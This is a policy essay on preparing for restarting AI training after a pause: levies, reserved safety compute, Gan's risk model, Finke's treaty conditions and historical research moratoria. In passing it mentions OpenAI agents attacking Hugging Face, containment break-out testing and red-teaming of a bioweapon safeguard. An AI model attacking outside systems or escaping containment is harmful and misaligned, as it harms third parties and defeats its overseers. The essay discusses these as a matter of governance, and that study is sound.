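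These are good arguments against using a compute tax to pay everyone an income, but they matter much less for a fund of $2 billion. As Albrecht notes, the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. A 0.5 per cent tax therefore causes roughly one four-hundredth of the loss of a 10 per cent tax, while raising about one-twentieth as much. A chip buyer is unlikely to move a data centre abroad to save half a per cent. Compute is still hard to define as a tax base, which is a good reason to prefer taxing revenue or electricity.

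Taxes can also discourage harmful activities. But a pause already forbids the training its designers consider dangerous, so there is little reason to set a preparation levy high enough to change anyone's behaviour.

Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) accepts that a compute tax is inefficient, but defends it as a last resort for a government that has nearly exhausted better taxes and faces a debt crisis. That defence does not apply to the reference programme, which general taxes could easily fund. The argument for a levy is that the companies creating the risk should pay to reduce it, and that a dedicated source of funding may be easier to protect than a yearly appropriation.

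### Using the tax system to encourage safety

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose using taxes to change what companies do. They argue that developers keep the rewards from powerful models while the public bears the harm, so companies invest too little in safety. They would give tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI, and impose rising tax penalties on companies that break the rules. The penalties would pay for public safety research.

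Credits could work well during a pause, when developers have staff and computing power to spare. They would have to be refundable, meaning that the government pays a company the difference if it owes less tax than the credit is worth. Otherwise a developer with no taxable profit would get no immediate benefit. Relabelling would be a problem too, so officials would need to check the claims.

Penalties are a poor source of regular income because they bring in nothing if everyone obeys the rules. Managers who depended on them would also benefit from violations of the pause. The programme should treat any penalties as extra income, and the credits need their own budget. If the credits cost $500 million a year, a levy that raised $2 billion would leave $1.5 billion for everything else.

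### Keeping the income steady

AI revenue can change quickly. Anthropic earned $4.59 billion in 2025, so a 1.7 per cent tax would have raised only $78 million from it. At its latest annual revenue rate, the same tax would raise about $1.15 billion a year. A fixed-rate levy would soon collect far too much or too little.

A law can instead set a revenue target and let the tax authority adjust the rate each year. Suppose chip sales fall to three-quarters of their original level in the second year of a pause and to half in the third, then stay there. The table compares a fixed rate of 0.46 per cent with one that the authority resets every January based on the previous year's sales.

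| Year | Chip sales ($ billion) | Fixed rate raises ($ billion) | Adjusted rate | Adjusted rate raises ($ billion) | Shortfall with adjusted rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 2.00 | 0.46% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 323 | 1.50 | 0.46% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 215 | 1.00 | 0.62% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 215 | 1.00 | 0.93% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 215 | 1.00 | 0.93% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Total | | 6.50 | | 8.83 | 1.17 |

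The fixed rate leaves the programme $3.5 billion short. The adjusted rate still leaves it $1.17 billion short, because it is always a year behind the fall in sales. A reserve of about $1.2 billion would cover that gap. Congress could fill the reserve by starting the levy before the pause, by charging 0.74 per cent in the first year, or by taking a one-time payment worth about 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares. A reserve this size is much less tempting to raid than a lump sum of $10 billion.

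The rate needs a ceiling. If chip sales fell by 90 per cent, the authority would have to charge 4.6 per cent to raise $2 billion, which could drive away many of the remaining buyers and push the rate up again. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, the levy could reach its target as long as sales stayed above $200 billion.

Below that level, the general budget would have to make up the difference. The original law should appropriate the money automatically once the levy and the reserve fall short, because a separate vote could take months. If companies avoided the levy, taxpayers would bear part of the cost, so the law could let the tax authority recover the money through a higher rate in later years, up to the ceiling. A guaranteed total would also make supplanting less of a concern.

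A revenue target also means that the programme's managers gain nothing from ending the pause early, because the programme receives $2 billion a year whether AI companies are growing or shrinking. They might still want to prolong the pause if their funding stopped when it did. The levy should therefore run for the full five years even if the restrictions lift after three. Developers would then save no tax by getting the preparation declared complete, although they would still have a strong commercial reason to resume training.

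## Reserving computing power for safety research

A law could make AI developers set aside part of their own chips for safety research, so the programme wouldn't have to turn levy money into computing power. This could also let researchers study the newest models, which developers keep on their own systems and which can't be studied on chips rented elsewhere. A legislature could divert levy money to roads or hospitals, but it couldn't do that with a developer's chips. It could lower the required share, but only by openly changing the rule.

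The developer can divert the chips much more easily, because it always has other uses for them. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers outside the main language-model work often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. The shortage may get worse, as OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that compute could become a more important limit on research as other bottlenecks shrink.

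### What developers have promised

OpenAI's best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety research failed within a year. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to this and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned.

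OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most sources said the problem got worse after the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start. The team's share depended on quarterly budget meetings and on Sutskever's influence in them, so OpenAI had never really reserved it.

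The wording of OpenAI's promise made it hard to enforce. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 per cent of the total four years later.

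OpenAI moved compute towards safety again in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported the shift in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Altman described it as "a lot of compute" in an interview quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not give safety's share of total compute, but it estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running the models being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

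*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides two more figures. In 2024, Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The table converts both figures into shares of a developer's total compute, assuming that 55 per cent of the total goes to research of all kinds and that research compute is divided in the same proportions as the research budget.

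| Promise, proposal or estimate | Percentage | Of what | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | At most 20%, shrinking as the company adds chips |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least 33% | Research and development budgets | At least 18% |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | About 20% | Inference compute being monitored | Depends on how much the company monitors |
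| Anthropic, one week of 2026 | About 6% | Research compute | About 3% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25% | All compute | 25% |

A law that reserves a percentage of a developer's compute for safety research should define it as a share of all the compute the developer uses each quarter. Otherwise, the developer could apply the percentage to a smaller or older total, or put off the whole obligation until the last year.

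### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, reserving at least 70 per cent of a developer's compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training better models. Outside auditors would check the shares.

Without the customer minimum, a developer could use the required 25 per cent of its compute for safety and the other 75 per cent for training. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and would adjust the minimums if progress was too fast. IFP, an American think tank, suggests a similar approach based on thresholds. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to be dangerous and set a threshold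 for each. If a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety research.

The customer share needs a careful definition. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that feeds training inside the laboratory, such as when a model generates practice problems and solutions to train its successor. If a rule required only that 70 per cent of compute go to "inference", a developer could use most of its compute for the next model. Sales to outsiders could also be a loophole if the customer was a subsidiary or another AI developer that used the model's output for training.

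### Publication as a substitute for defining safety research

The hardest part of any rule that reserves computing power for safety research is distinguishing that research from capability research. OpenAI lists better reward models among its alignment work. A reward model scores a system's behaviour during training, so a better one can make the system both more honest and more capable. The company's organisation chart doesn't separate the two kinds of research either, because OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

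Lifland and colleagues would require the developer to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check only that it had done so, which is far easier than judging a researcher's purpose. A company that used the reserve to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors, and outsiders could spot the worst abuses.

This works best against a company with a lead. A developer in third place loses less by publishing a capability advance, and might want the leader's advantage to shrink. The advance would also reach developers in countries outside the pause. Lifland and colleagues expect slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Published capability research would partly undo that effect.

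Some good safety research could help an attacker if published, such as a paper on how to get past a model's safeguards or a test of its knowledge of biological weapons. The publication rule therefore needs exceptions, but a company could easily use them to hide capability work. One solution is to let government testers read everything the company withholds and to publish the number of exceptions and the compute they used.

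The company also keeps an advantage after publication, because its researchers learn from failed experiments and know the results months before anyone else. The volume of code could also be a problem, since competitors will look only for what helps them. The reference programme could pay a few dozen outside researchers to read a sample.

### Gan's model of who should give up compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The developer divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

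x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Its speed depends on how good the current model is at research, φ(F), and on the compute that capability research receives, which is the share x of the total stock K:

speed of F = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the research share slows progress by about 29 per cent. Cutting it from 50 per cent to the 5 per cent that the AI Futures Project would allow slows progress to about a third of its former speed. Safety research meanwhile builds up knowledge, S:

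speed of S = σ × [½ + ½√(s / 5%)]

Here σ is the knowledge gained in a month when safety research gets 5 per cent of the compute. Half of that knowledge requires no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying the models it has in use. Compute has diminishing returns for the other half, so doubling the safety share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The monthly risk of losing control of AI, λ, has two parts:

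λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of F] × e^(−S)

The first part, h, is the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability. The second, k, is the danger of each increase in capability, however long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's baseline, capability research gets 50 per cent of compute, safety 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan then lets the regulator take away services worth 11.5 per cent of what customers would have received over the period, or about two months of service. If safety gets a constant share of compute throughout the period, that share rises to 14.8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58 per cent.

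Giving safety more compute early works better. If safety starts with more than a third of the compute and drops back to 5 per cent halfway up the capability scale, the probability falls to 51 per cent. Knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and customers lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. But this assumes that researchers learn as much from weak models as from strong ones. Gan calculates that for safety's compute to grow relative to customers' over the period, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple. That is plausible if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

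The extra compute could also come from capability research, but then customers have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once the takeoff period ends. In the baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm if they will eventually receive more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, a share Gan calls the funding threshold. Below that share, taking it from capability research does less harm. If customers can use every chip that capability research no longer needs, they end up with 95 per cent, so the extra compute should come from them. They stay at 45 per cent if they can use none of those chips, and then capability research should give up compute too.

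The threshold depends heavily on how quickly customers' benefit from extra compute tails off. Changing that assumption moves it from 43 per cent to 240 per cent, and above 100 per cent, taking compute from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers. The choice also depends on how much compute research has to begin with. Gan notes that in the first half of 2026 at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. On that figure, the extra safety compute should come from capability research, though the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

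The fall from 75 to 51 per cent likewise follows from Gan's inputs. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does a judgement that better regulation would reduce it to 40 per cent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and chooses σ to match it. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works, so the model can't be evidence that it does. If the initial risk is 25 per cent, the same rule reduces it to 14 per cent. Gan also assumes in the baseline that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where it continues, a constant-share rule with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 per cent.

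### When a pause has already stopped capability research

During a full pause, capability research has no compute left, so any further compute for safety can come only from customers, and the funding threshold no longer matters. The pause also frees half of the developer's chips. With 70 per cent of the compute instead of 45 per cent, customers would receive services worth about 25 per cent more by Gan's measure. If they had no use for more than 45 per cent, safety research could use up to 55 per cent without reducing the services they receive.

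The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, after which the developer returns to its old shares. Only the 5 per cent row comes from the paper.

| Safety share during the pause | Speed of learning (5% share = 1) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 57% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 40% |
| 15% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 16% |

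Even a pause with no safety compute reduces the risk from 75 to 57 per cent, because half of all learning is assumed to need none. A drafter who doubts that assumption would expect much less from the pause and more from the reserve. Returns also diminish quickly. Reserving the first 5 per cent of compute lowers the risk by 17 percentage points, while raising the reserve from 25 to 50 per cent lowers it by only 8.

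The case for using computing power early is weaker in a pause. Knowledge gained in the eleventh month is as useful for making the restart safe as knowledge gained in the first, and diminishing returns favour giving safety research a steady share of computing power throughout. Using more of it early still makes sense if the pause might end ahead of schedule.

In Gan's model, the 12-month pause also stops the growth in compute, but real companies might keep installing chips during a pause. If they did, AI would pass through the dangerous levels faster once training resumed. This lowers the risk in the model, because part of the danger builds up with each month AI spends at a given level. That result is less credible if rapid progress leaves people too little time to react.

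### How a developer could game the reserve

Nobody yet audits the share of compute that goes to safety research. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no share of compute for safety. Developers' records are also poor. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 per cent estimate relied on rough labels. A law should therefore require developers to label each job when it starts, and auditors could compare a random sample of labels with the code. OpenAI may already have a tool that could help, as its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, announced in November 2026, for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

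A developer could label capability research as safety research, especially if it can use the publication exceptions. Gan's results suggest that checking for this is worthwhile. When the regulator has to set the shares without knowing how safety research works, its chosen rule can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best rule would. Learning whether safety work also advances capability eliminates this difference, while learning whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce it. During a pause, auditors could run standard capability tests on any model that a developer changes with reserved compute. If the score rose by more than a set margin, the developer would have to stop the project, and its compute would not count toward the reserved share.

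Counting routine protection as safety research is another kind of relabelling. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to break out of the systems that contain them. This work is useful, but the company needs it to operate at all. Monitoring could use up even more of the reserve. If a developer used 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers, and monitoring all of that use required 20 per cent as much compute again, monitoring would take 14 per cent of the developer's total compute. That is more than half of a 25 per cent reserve. The law should count such work separately from the reserve, for the same reason that a maintenance-of-effort rule protects existing budgets.

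Safety researchers can receive a much smaller share of computing power than the share of chips reserved for them. If a developer has 100,000 chips and reserves the oldest 25,000, which run at a third of the speed of the others, it has reserved 25 per cent of its chips but only 10 per cent of its computing power. If safety jobs also run just 40 per cent of the time, because other work takes priority, the real share is about 4 per cent. Auditors should count the computation that safety researchers actually receive, measured on a standard task, and compare how long safety jobs and other jobs wait in the queue. A developer could still run pointless experiments to reach its quota, which is another reason to have outside researchers read the results.

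A developer could have to reserve more chips than its safety researchers can use. The reference programme has 20,000 chips for 2,000 researchers and engineers, or ten each. A developer with 400,000 chips would have to reserve 100,000, worth about $2.6 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour, which is more than the whole reference programme costs. At ten chips per person, that is enough for 10,000 people, while the Superalignment team had about 25. Each person may be able to use more chips as AI agents run many of the experiments, but people still have to choose the questions and check the answers.

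The law could set a minimum number of safety staff, or start with a smaller reserve and raise it as the field grows. It could also let universities and government testers use any reserved computing power that the company's own researchers don't, with access to the newest models under the company's security rules. The company would then have a reason to hire its own safety researchers, because using the full reserve would keep outsiders off its systems.

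## Writing deliverables that must be finished before restrictions lift

Money and computing power make preparation possible, but they don't ensure that anyone finishes it. Required deliverables can ensure this if drafters word them well. The wording has to be specific enough that no one can declare a requirement met too early, and the requirement has to be achievable so that a temporary pause doesn't become a permanent ban.

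### Finke's criteria and grades

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how to end a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. The cap would rise each time a relaxation condition was met, probably several times over the treaty's life. Finke looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most only set out how a single country could leave.

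Finke judges a relaxation condition by four criteria, given here in his order of importance. Accuracy means meeting the condition shows the risks have really fallen, even if some people try to meet it on paper and others try to block it. Preservation of sovereignty means a country can still leave if it changes its mind about AI. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition is met, from evidence that all parties trust. Precedent means something similar has worked before.

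He then grades seven types of condition. The last two columns total his grades, counting high as three points, medium as two and low as one. The first total weights the criteria equally, and the second weights them 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order of importance.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Equal weights | Finke's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 8 | 19 |
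| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 9 | 19 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 7 | 17 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 8 | 21 |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 7 | 18 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 8 | 23 |
| Conditions that a later body will write | N/A | N/A | High | Medium | – | – |

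The fixed time limit scores best when all the criteria are weighted equally, so the case for tying relaxation to preparation depends on giving accuracy much more weight than the others. That seems right for a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the grades are one researcher's judgement, and a government that mainly feared cheating by its rivals might reasonably prefer a fixed time limit.

Progress in preparedness is the only type of condition for lifting restrictions with a high grade for accuracy, because it is the only one that directly concerns whether people can handle more capable AI. A set date could arrive before anyone has learned to control the technology. A year without incidents shows little about models that nobody has trained yet, and Finke points out that someone who wanted the restrictions to stay could cause an incident on purpose.

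The drawback is that research progress is much harder to check than a calendar date. Finke's medium grade for verifiability looks generous for some of his own examples. One is a model whose every output researchers can explain through a complete list of the concepts it uses, and he concedes that there is no agreed test for this. The longer paper behind MIRI's draft treaty has a similar problem, because one of its conditions is an established consensus that alignment methods work.

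The parties could ask a council of experts to decide. Finke considers having the council estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. But governments may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more willing to take risks, and they would resent being bound by its answer. He also considers asking the council narrower technical questions, which is more promising because people can argue about the evidence for each one.

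### Leaving the conditions to a new body

Finke recommends a five-year agreement and leaves it to a new organisation to propose, during those years, the conditions for relaxing restrictions. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by the end of year five, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave early after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

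Finke's precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to research on the ozone layer without binding limits on emissions. The Montreal Protocol added the limits two years later. Finke would reverse the order by restricting AI first and working out later when to relax the restrictions. This would let the new organisation see how research goes under the limits before it writes any tests.

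The plan is weak at the end of year five because an extension needs agreement. A country that wanted to resume training could apparently reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. The reference programme could also spend its whole $10 billion before anyone knew which tests its work had to pass. A drafter could fix both problems by including provisional conditions in the original agreement, to apply until the parties accepted better ones. The organisation could publish its first proposals after a year, while the programme still had most of its money.

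### The parts of a deliverable

To be usable, a deliverable needs a defined result, a test, required evidence, an owner, a budget, a deadline and a plan for what happens if the owner misses it. Protection against biological misuse is a good example because researchers have already tried a test of this kind. Finke describes *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which testers with a financial incentive spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten, though testers often got some. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people got answers to every question within five days.

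The figures in this draft are illustrative:

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Result wanted | A model above the capability threshold gives no useful help with biological weapons, even to skilled people trying to trick it |
| Test | Paid testers try for 30,000 hours to get answers to secret questions, and the public then tries for 30 days; nobody gets a usable answer, and the model still answers 95% of ordinary biology questions |
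| Evidence | Complete logs of every attempt, including failed trials of the safeguard; a second team repeats part of the test |
| Owner | The head of a safeguards laboratory, with power to hire, spend and demand access to models |
| Budget | $66 million a year for three years, for 100 researchers and 1,000 chips; $10 million for the test |
| Deadline | First official attempt by the end of year three, then one every six months |
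| Default if missed | The cap stays, funding continues for a year, and an outside panel recommends within 90 days whether to continue, change or replace the work |

The model must answer ordinary questions because otherwise one that refused to discuss biology at all would pass. The length of the test also matters. If testers find no way through in a given number of hours, the true rate could still be as high as about three successes in that many hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 hours without a success, the rate could therefore still be one per 1,000 hours, and attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the released model could succeed 100 times. After 30,000 hours without a success, that number falls to ten. Both estimates assume that attackers are no more skilled than the testers.

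The system in the 2025 paper would have failed this test, and perhaps every system will. The last row of the table covers that possibility. Without a stated default, a missed deadline leads to an argument about what the law meant, at a time when both sides have a lot at stake.

### Reports and test results

Unlike the draft, a requirement to "submit a plan for preventing biological misuse" would let a developer comply by sending in a document, even if its model is still as easy to trick as before. Finke suggests a condition of this type for social disruption, under which governments would file contingency plans for advanced AI. Plans are useful, but they don't show that anyone can carry them out.

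Governments may not even file the required deliverables. Countries in the Paris Agreement had to submit new emissions targets by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

A test result is better evidence than a report, although it covers only what the test measures. A model that reveals no biological secrets could still help with a cyberattack. Some kinds of preparation, such as readiness for mass unemployment, have no laboratory test, but a practical exercise is often possible instead. For instance, the law could require a hospital system to restore services within 48 hours after outsiders shut down part of its network in a drill, rather than submit a cyber-defence plan. Reports are best kept for facts that officials need but no drill could establish, such as the number of inspectors a regulator employs.

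### The odds of finishing everything

Requiring several deliverables makes a pause much less likely to end on time. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of completion within five years. The chance of finishing all five in that time is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With ten deliverables it would be 11 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of finishing all five would require a chance of nearly 96 per cent for each.

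Accepting any four of the five raises the chance of success to 74 per cent, including a 41 per cent chance (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) that exactly four are finished. But the one left unfinished would probably be the hardest, which may also be the one that matters most for safety. A drafter could instead make two of the five essential and require any two of the other three, which gives a 57 per cent chance of success.

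| Rule | Chance of meeting it in five years |
|---|---|
| All five | 33% |
| Both essential ones and at least two of the other three | 57% |
| Both essential ones, whatever happens to the rest | 64% |
| Any four of the five | 74% |

The deliverables would share a budget, a labour market and a government, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that funding collapses and nothing gets finished. If each deliverable still has an 80 per cent chance overall, then each has an 89 per cent chance when funding holds. The overall chance of finishing all five rises to 50 per cent, and of finishing at least four to 81 per cent. The figures that assume independence therefore probably understate the chance of finishing all five, as long as 80 per cent is a fair estimate for each deliverable. That estimate may be too high, because research deadlines often slip.

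### Lifting restrictions in stages

A law could combine several rules from that table. It could raise the computing cap to three times its original level when both essential deliverables are complete, ten times when two more are, and a hundred times when all five are. The chance of at least some relaxation within five years would then be 64 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the cap couldn't rise until all five were complete.

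Raising the cap in stages also reduces the damage from a mistake. If a safeguard passes its test but fails in use, developers will have trained models only slightly beyond the old limit. Finke worries that developers who expect the pause to end on a fixed date will spend it preparing for a burst of training as soon as it ends, and raising the cap in stages would limit that burst.

Each increase in the computing cap needs a new test, because a safeguard that works on one model may fail on a more capable one. The law should also let the government lower the cap again, though doing so will be hard because companies will by then have customers for the new models and more money for lobbyists. Capability can also grow under a fixed cap, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so the first increase could bring a larger jump in capability than the drafters intended.

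### The pause on gain-of-function research

Governments have tied research pauses to required work before. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. It may have covered 18 projects, according to a question-and-answer document from the U.S. Government (2014).

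Officials had to assess the risks and benefits, consult scientists and write the policy. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that they expected to finish in 2015, but they took until December 19, 2017, more than three years after the pause began. On that day the health department published a framework for reviewing dangerous projects before funding them, and the pause ended (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)).

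The policy was late but did get finished, probably because the government that imposed the pause could finish it without anyone else's help. But the condition only required a policy to exist. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, lists four projects reviewed since 2017. Reviewers approved two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the others. Those rejections show that the review had some effect, but four cases are too few to show whether it made research safer.

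The wording of the pause also left its scope open to dispute. Critics argue that it should have covered a study of bat coronaviruses involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH reportedly concluded that the study did not meet the criteria (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

Later governments kept replacing the policy. A 2024 version was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a new one within 120 days and had agencies suspend dangerous experiments in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House science office missed that deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and the policy appeared on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, but projects that might fall into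 that category can still get money after an independent review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Potentially dangerous work stayed paused until NIH wrote its own rules, which were due within another 120 days (NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

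The 2025 order set a deadline for the policy and, in effect, a default, because research stayed suspended while the policy was late. But the delay hurt the researchers and had very little effect on the office that caused it. An AI law could at least require the responsible official to explain a missed deadline to the legislature in public.

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The text, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes, committed members to a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest", and then to consider setting other limits.

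According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for calculating safe catches, and the commission's members accepted it. But the members agreed that whaling could not resume without an inspection scheme to stop countries from exceeding the limits. In 1992, 16 of the 28 countries present voted to set up a monitoring scheme and 11 abstained. Only Norway, which wanted the moratorium to end immediately, voted against it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

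An inspection scheme was reasonable to want, since a scientific limit is useless if nobody enforces it. Two years later, Animal People's *Whales for missiles* said the moratorium might end within a year. Instead, the commission's members spent more than a decade arguing about observers, DNA records of killed whales, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed allowing whaling again in stages, only in national waters for about the first five years. Some governments objected to linking the inspection scheme to the end of the moratorium at all.

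In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the ban. It needed a three-quarters majority but lost by 23 votes to 29, with five abstentions. The same meeting voted 25 to 3 to hold more talks, with 28 abstentions. By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse, and the working group recommended no further joint work. Norway had already resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

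The 1982 text set a deadline for the assessment but did not say what result would reopen whaling. It only required the members to "consider" a change, so finishing the science gave the whaling countries no right to resume. Many opponents of whaling also objected to killing whales at all, and no stock assessment could have resolved that objection. Some people likewise believe that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. If a legislature agrees with them, it should ban the technology openly instead of setting conditions it never expects anyone to meet.

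### California's ban on new reactors

California's 1976 law on nuclear waste has lasted even longer. It bars new nuclear plants until the state energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, partly because reactors could have unknown economic costs while no disposal site existed. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026), the energy commission has never made that finding.

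California wrote the condition, but it could be met only by the federal government, which had its own reasons to let the Yucca Mountain repository stall. In June 2026, two California members of Congress were still complaining that their colleagues avoided the subject of nuclear waste (E&E News, *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste*, 2026). The condition was sensible because the waste problem was real, and still is. But as a deliverable, it had no budget, no deadline and no owner within the state's control.

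Supporters of nuclear power have therefore tried to change the law. The Sierra Club, which opposes such changes, counts half a dozen failed bills in 20 years in its *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). A bill introduced in February 2026 would have let the state approve reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). The bill was partly a response to electricity demand from AI.

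The bill's author then reduced it to a study of nuclear power, due by July 2027. Senate staff doubted that six months was long enough to do the study well, and opponents predicted a biased result. Both complaints would apply to a hurried assessment of AI risk.

| | Gain-of-function pause | Whaling moratorium | California reactor ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required work | Assessment and a new policy | Assessment of stocks, later an inspection scheme | Federally approved permanent waste disposal |
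| Who had to do it | The government that imposed the pause | Member countries that disagreed about whaling | A different government |
| Completed? | Yes, about two years late | A method for safe catches, but not the inspection scheme | No |
| What followed | The pause ended in 2017; tighter rules in 2025 and 2026 | Some countries resumed whaling anyway | The ban was still in force in June 2026 |

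The three cases differ in many ways, but only one pause ended because its own condition was met, and in that case the people who set it up could finish the required work themselves. A national AI pause can copy that arrangement, but an international one can't fully do so, because any country whose contribution is required can withhold it.

### Who gains from delay

Companies that want to resume training have the strongest reason to get the work finished, since even a modest rise in their value would far exceed the cost of the reference programme. Each company would still prefer the others to pay, because completing the work lifts the restrictions for all of them. A levy solves this problem by requiring every company to contribute.

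Developers would choose to fund only the work required before they could restart. If lifting restrictions required a safeguard against biological misuse but not new vaccines, developers would put money and engineers into the safeguard, and the vaccines would depend on public funds. A drafter can therefore get important but unpopular work funded by making it an essential deliverable. But companies would be just as eager to pay for an easier test, so their money should go to the programme as a whole and not to the people who design the tests.

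The developer with the best released model might earn well during a pause, because no competitor could train a better one. It would then be in no hurry for the pause to end, and it could support additional requirements while appearing cautious.

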